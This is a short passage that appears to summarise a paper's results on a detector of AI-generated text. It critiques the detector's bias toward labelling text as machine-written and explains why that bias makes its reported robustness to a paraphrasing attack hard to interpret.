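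The detector was right 68.73% of the time, which the paper reports as a 9.46% improvement over the next best method. On some new domains, it tended to classify text as AI-generated, and its F1 score there under the paraphrasing attack was lower than a RoBERTa detector's. This tendency makes the result harder to interpret because the attack rewrites only AI-written text, so a detector that labeled every text AI-generated would resist it perfectly without being able to tell AI-written text from human writing.
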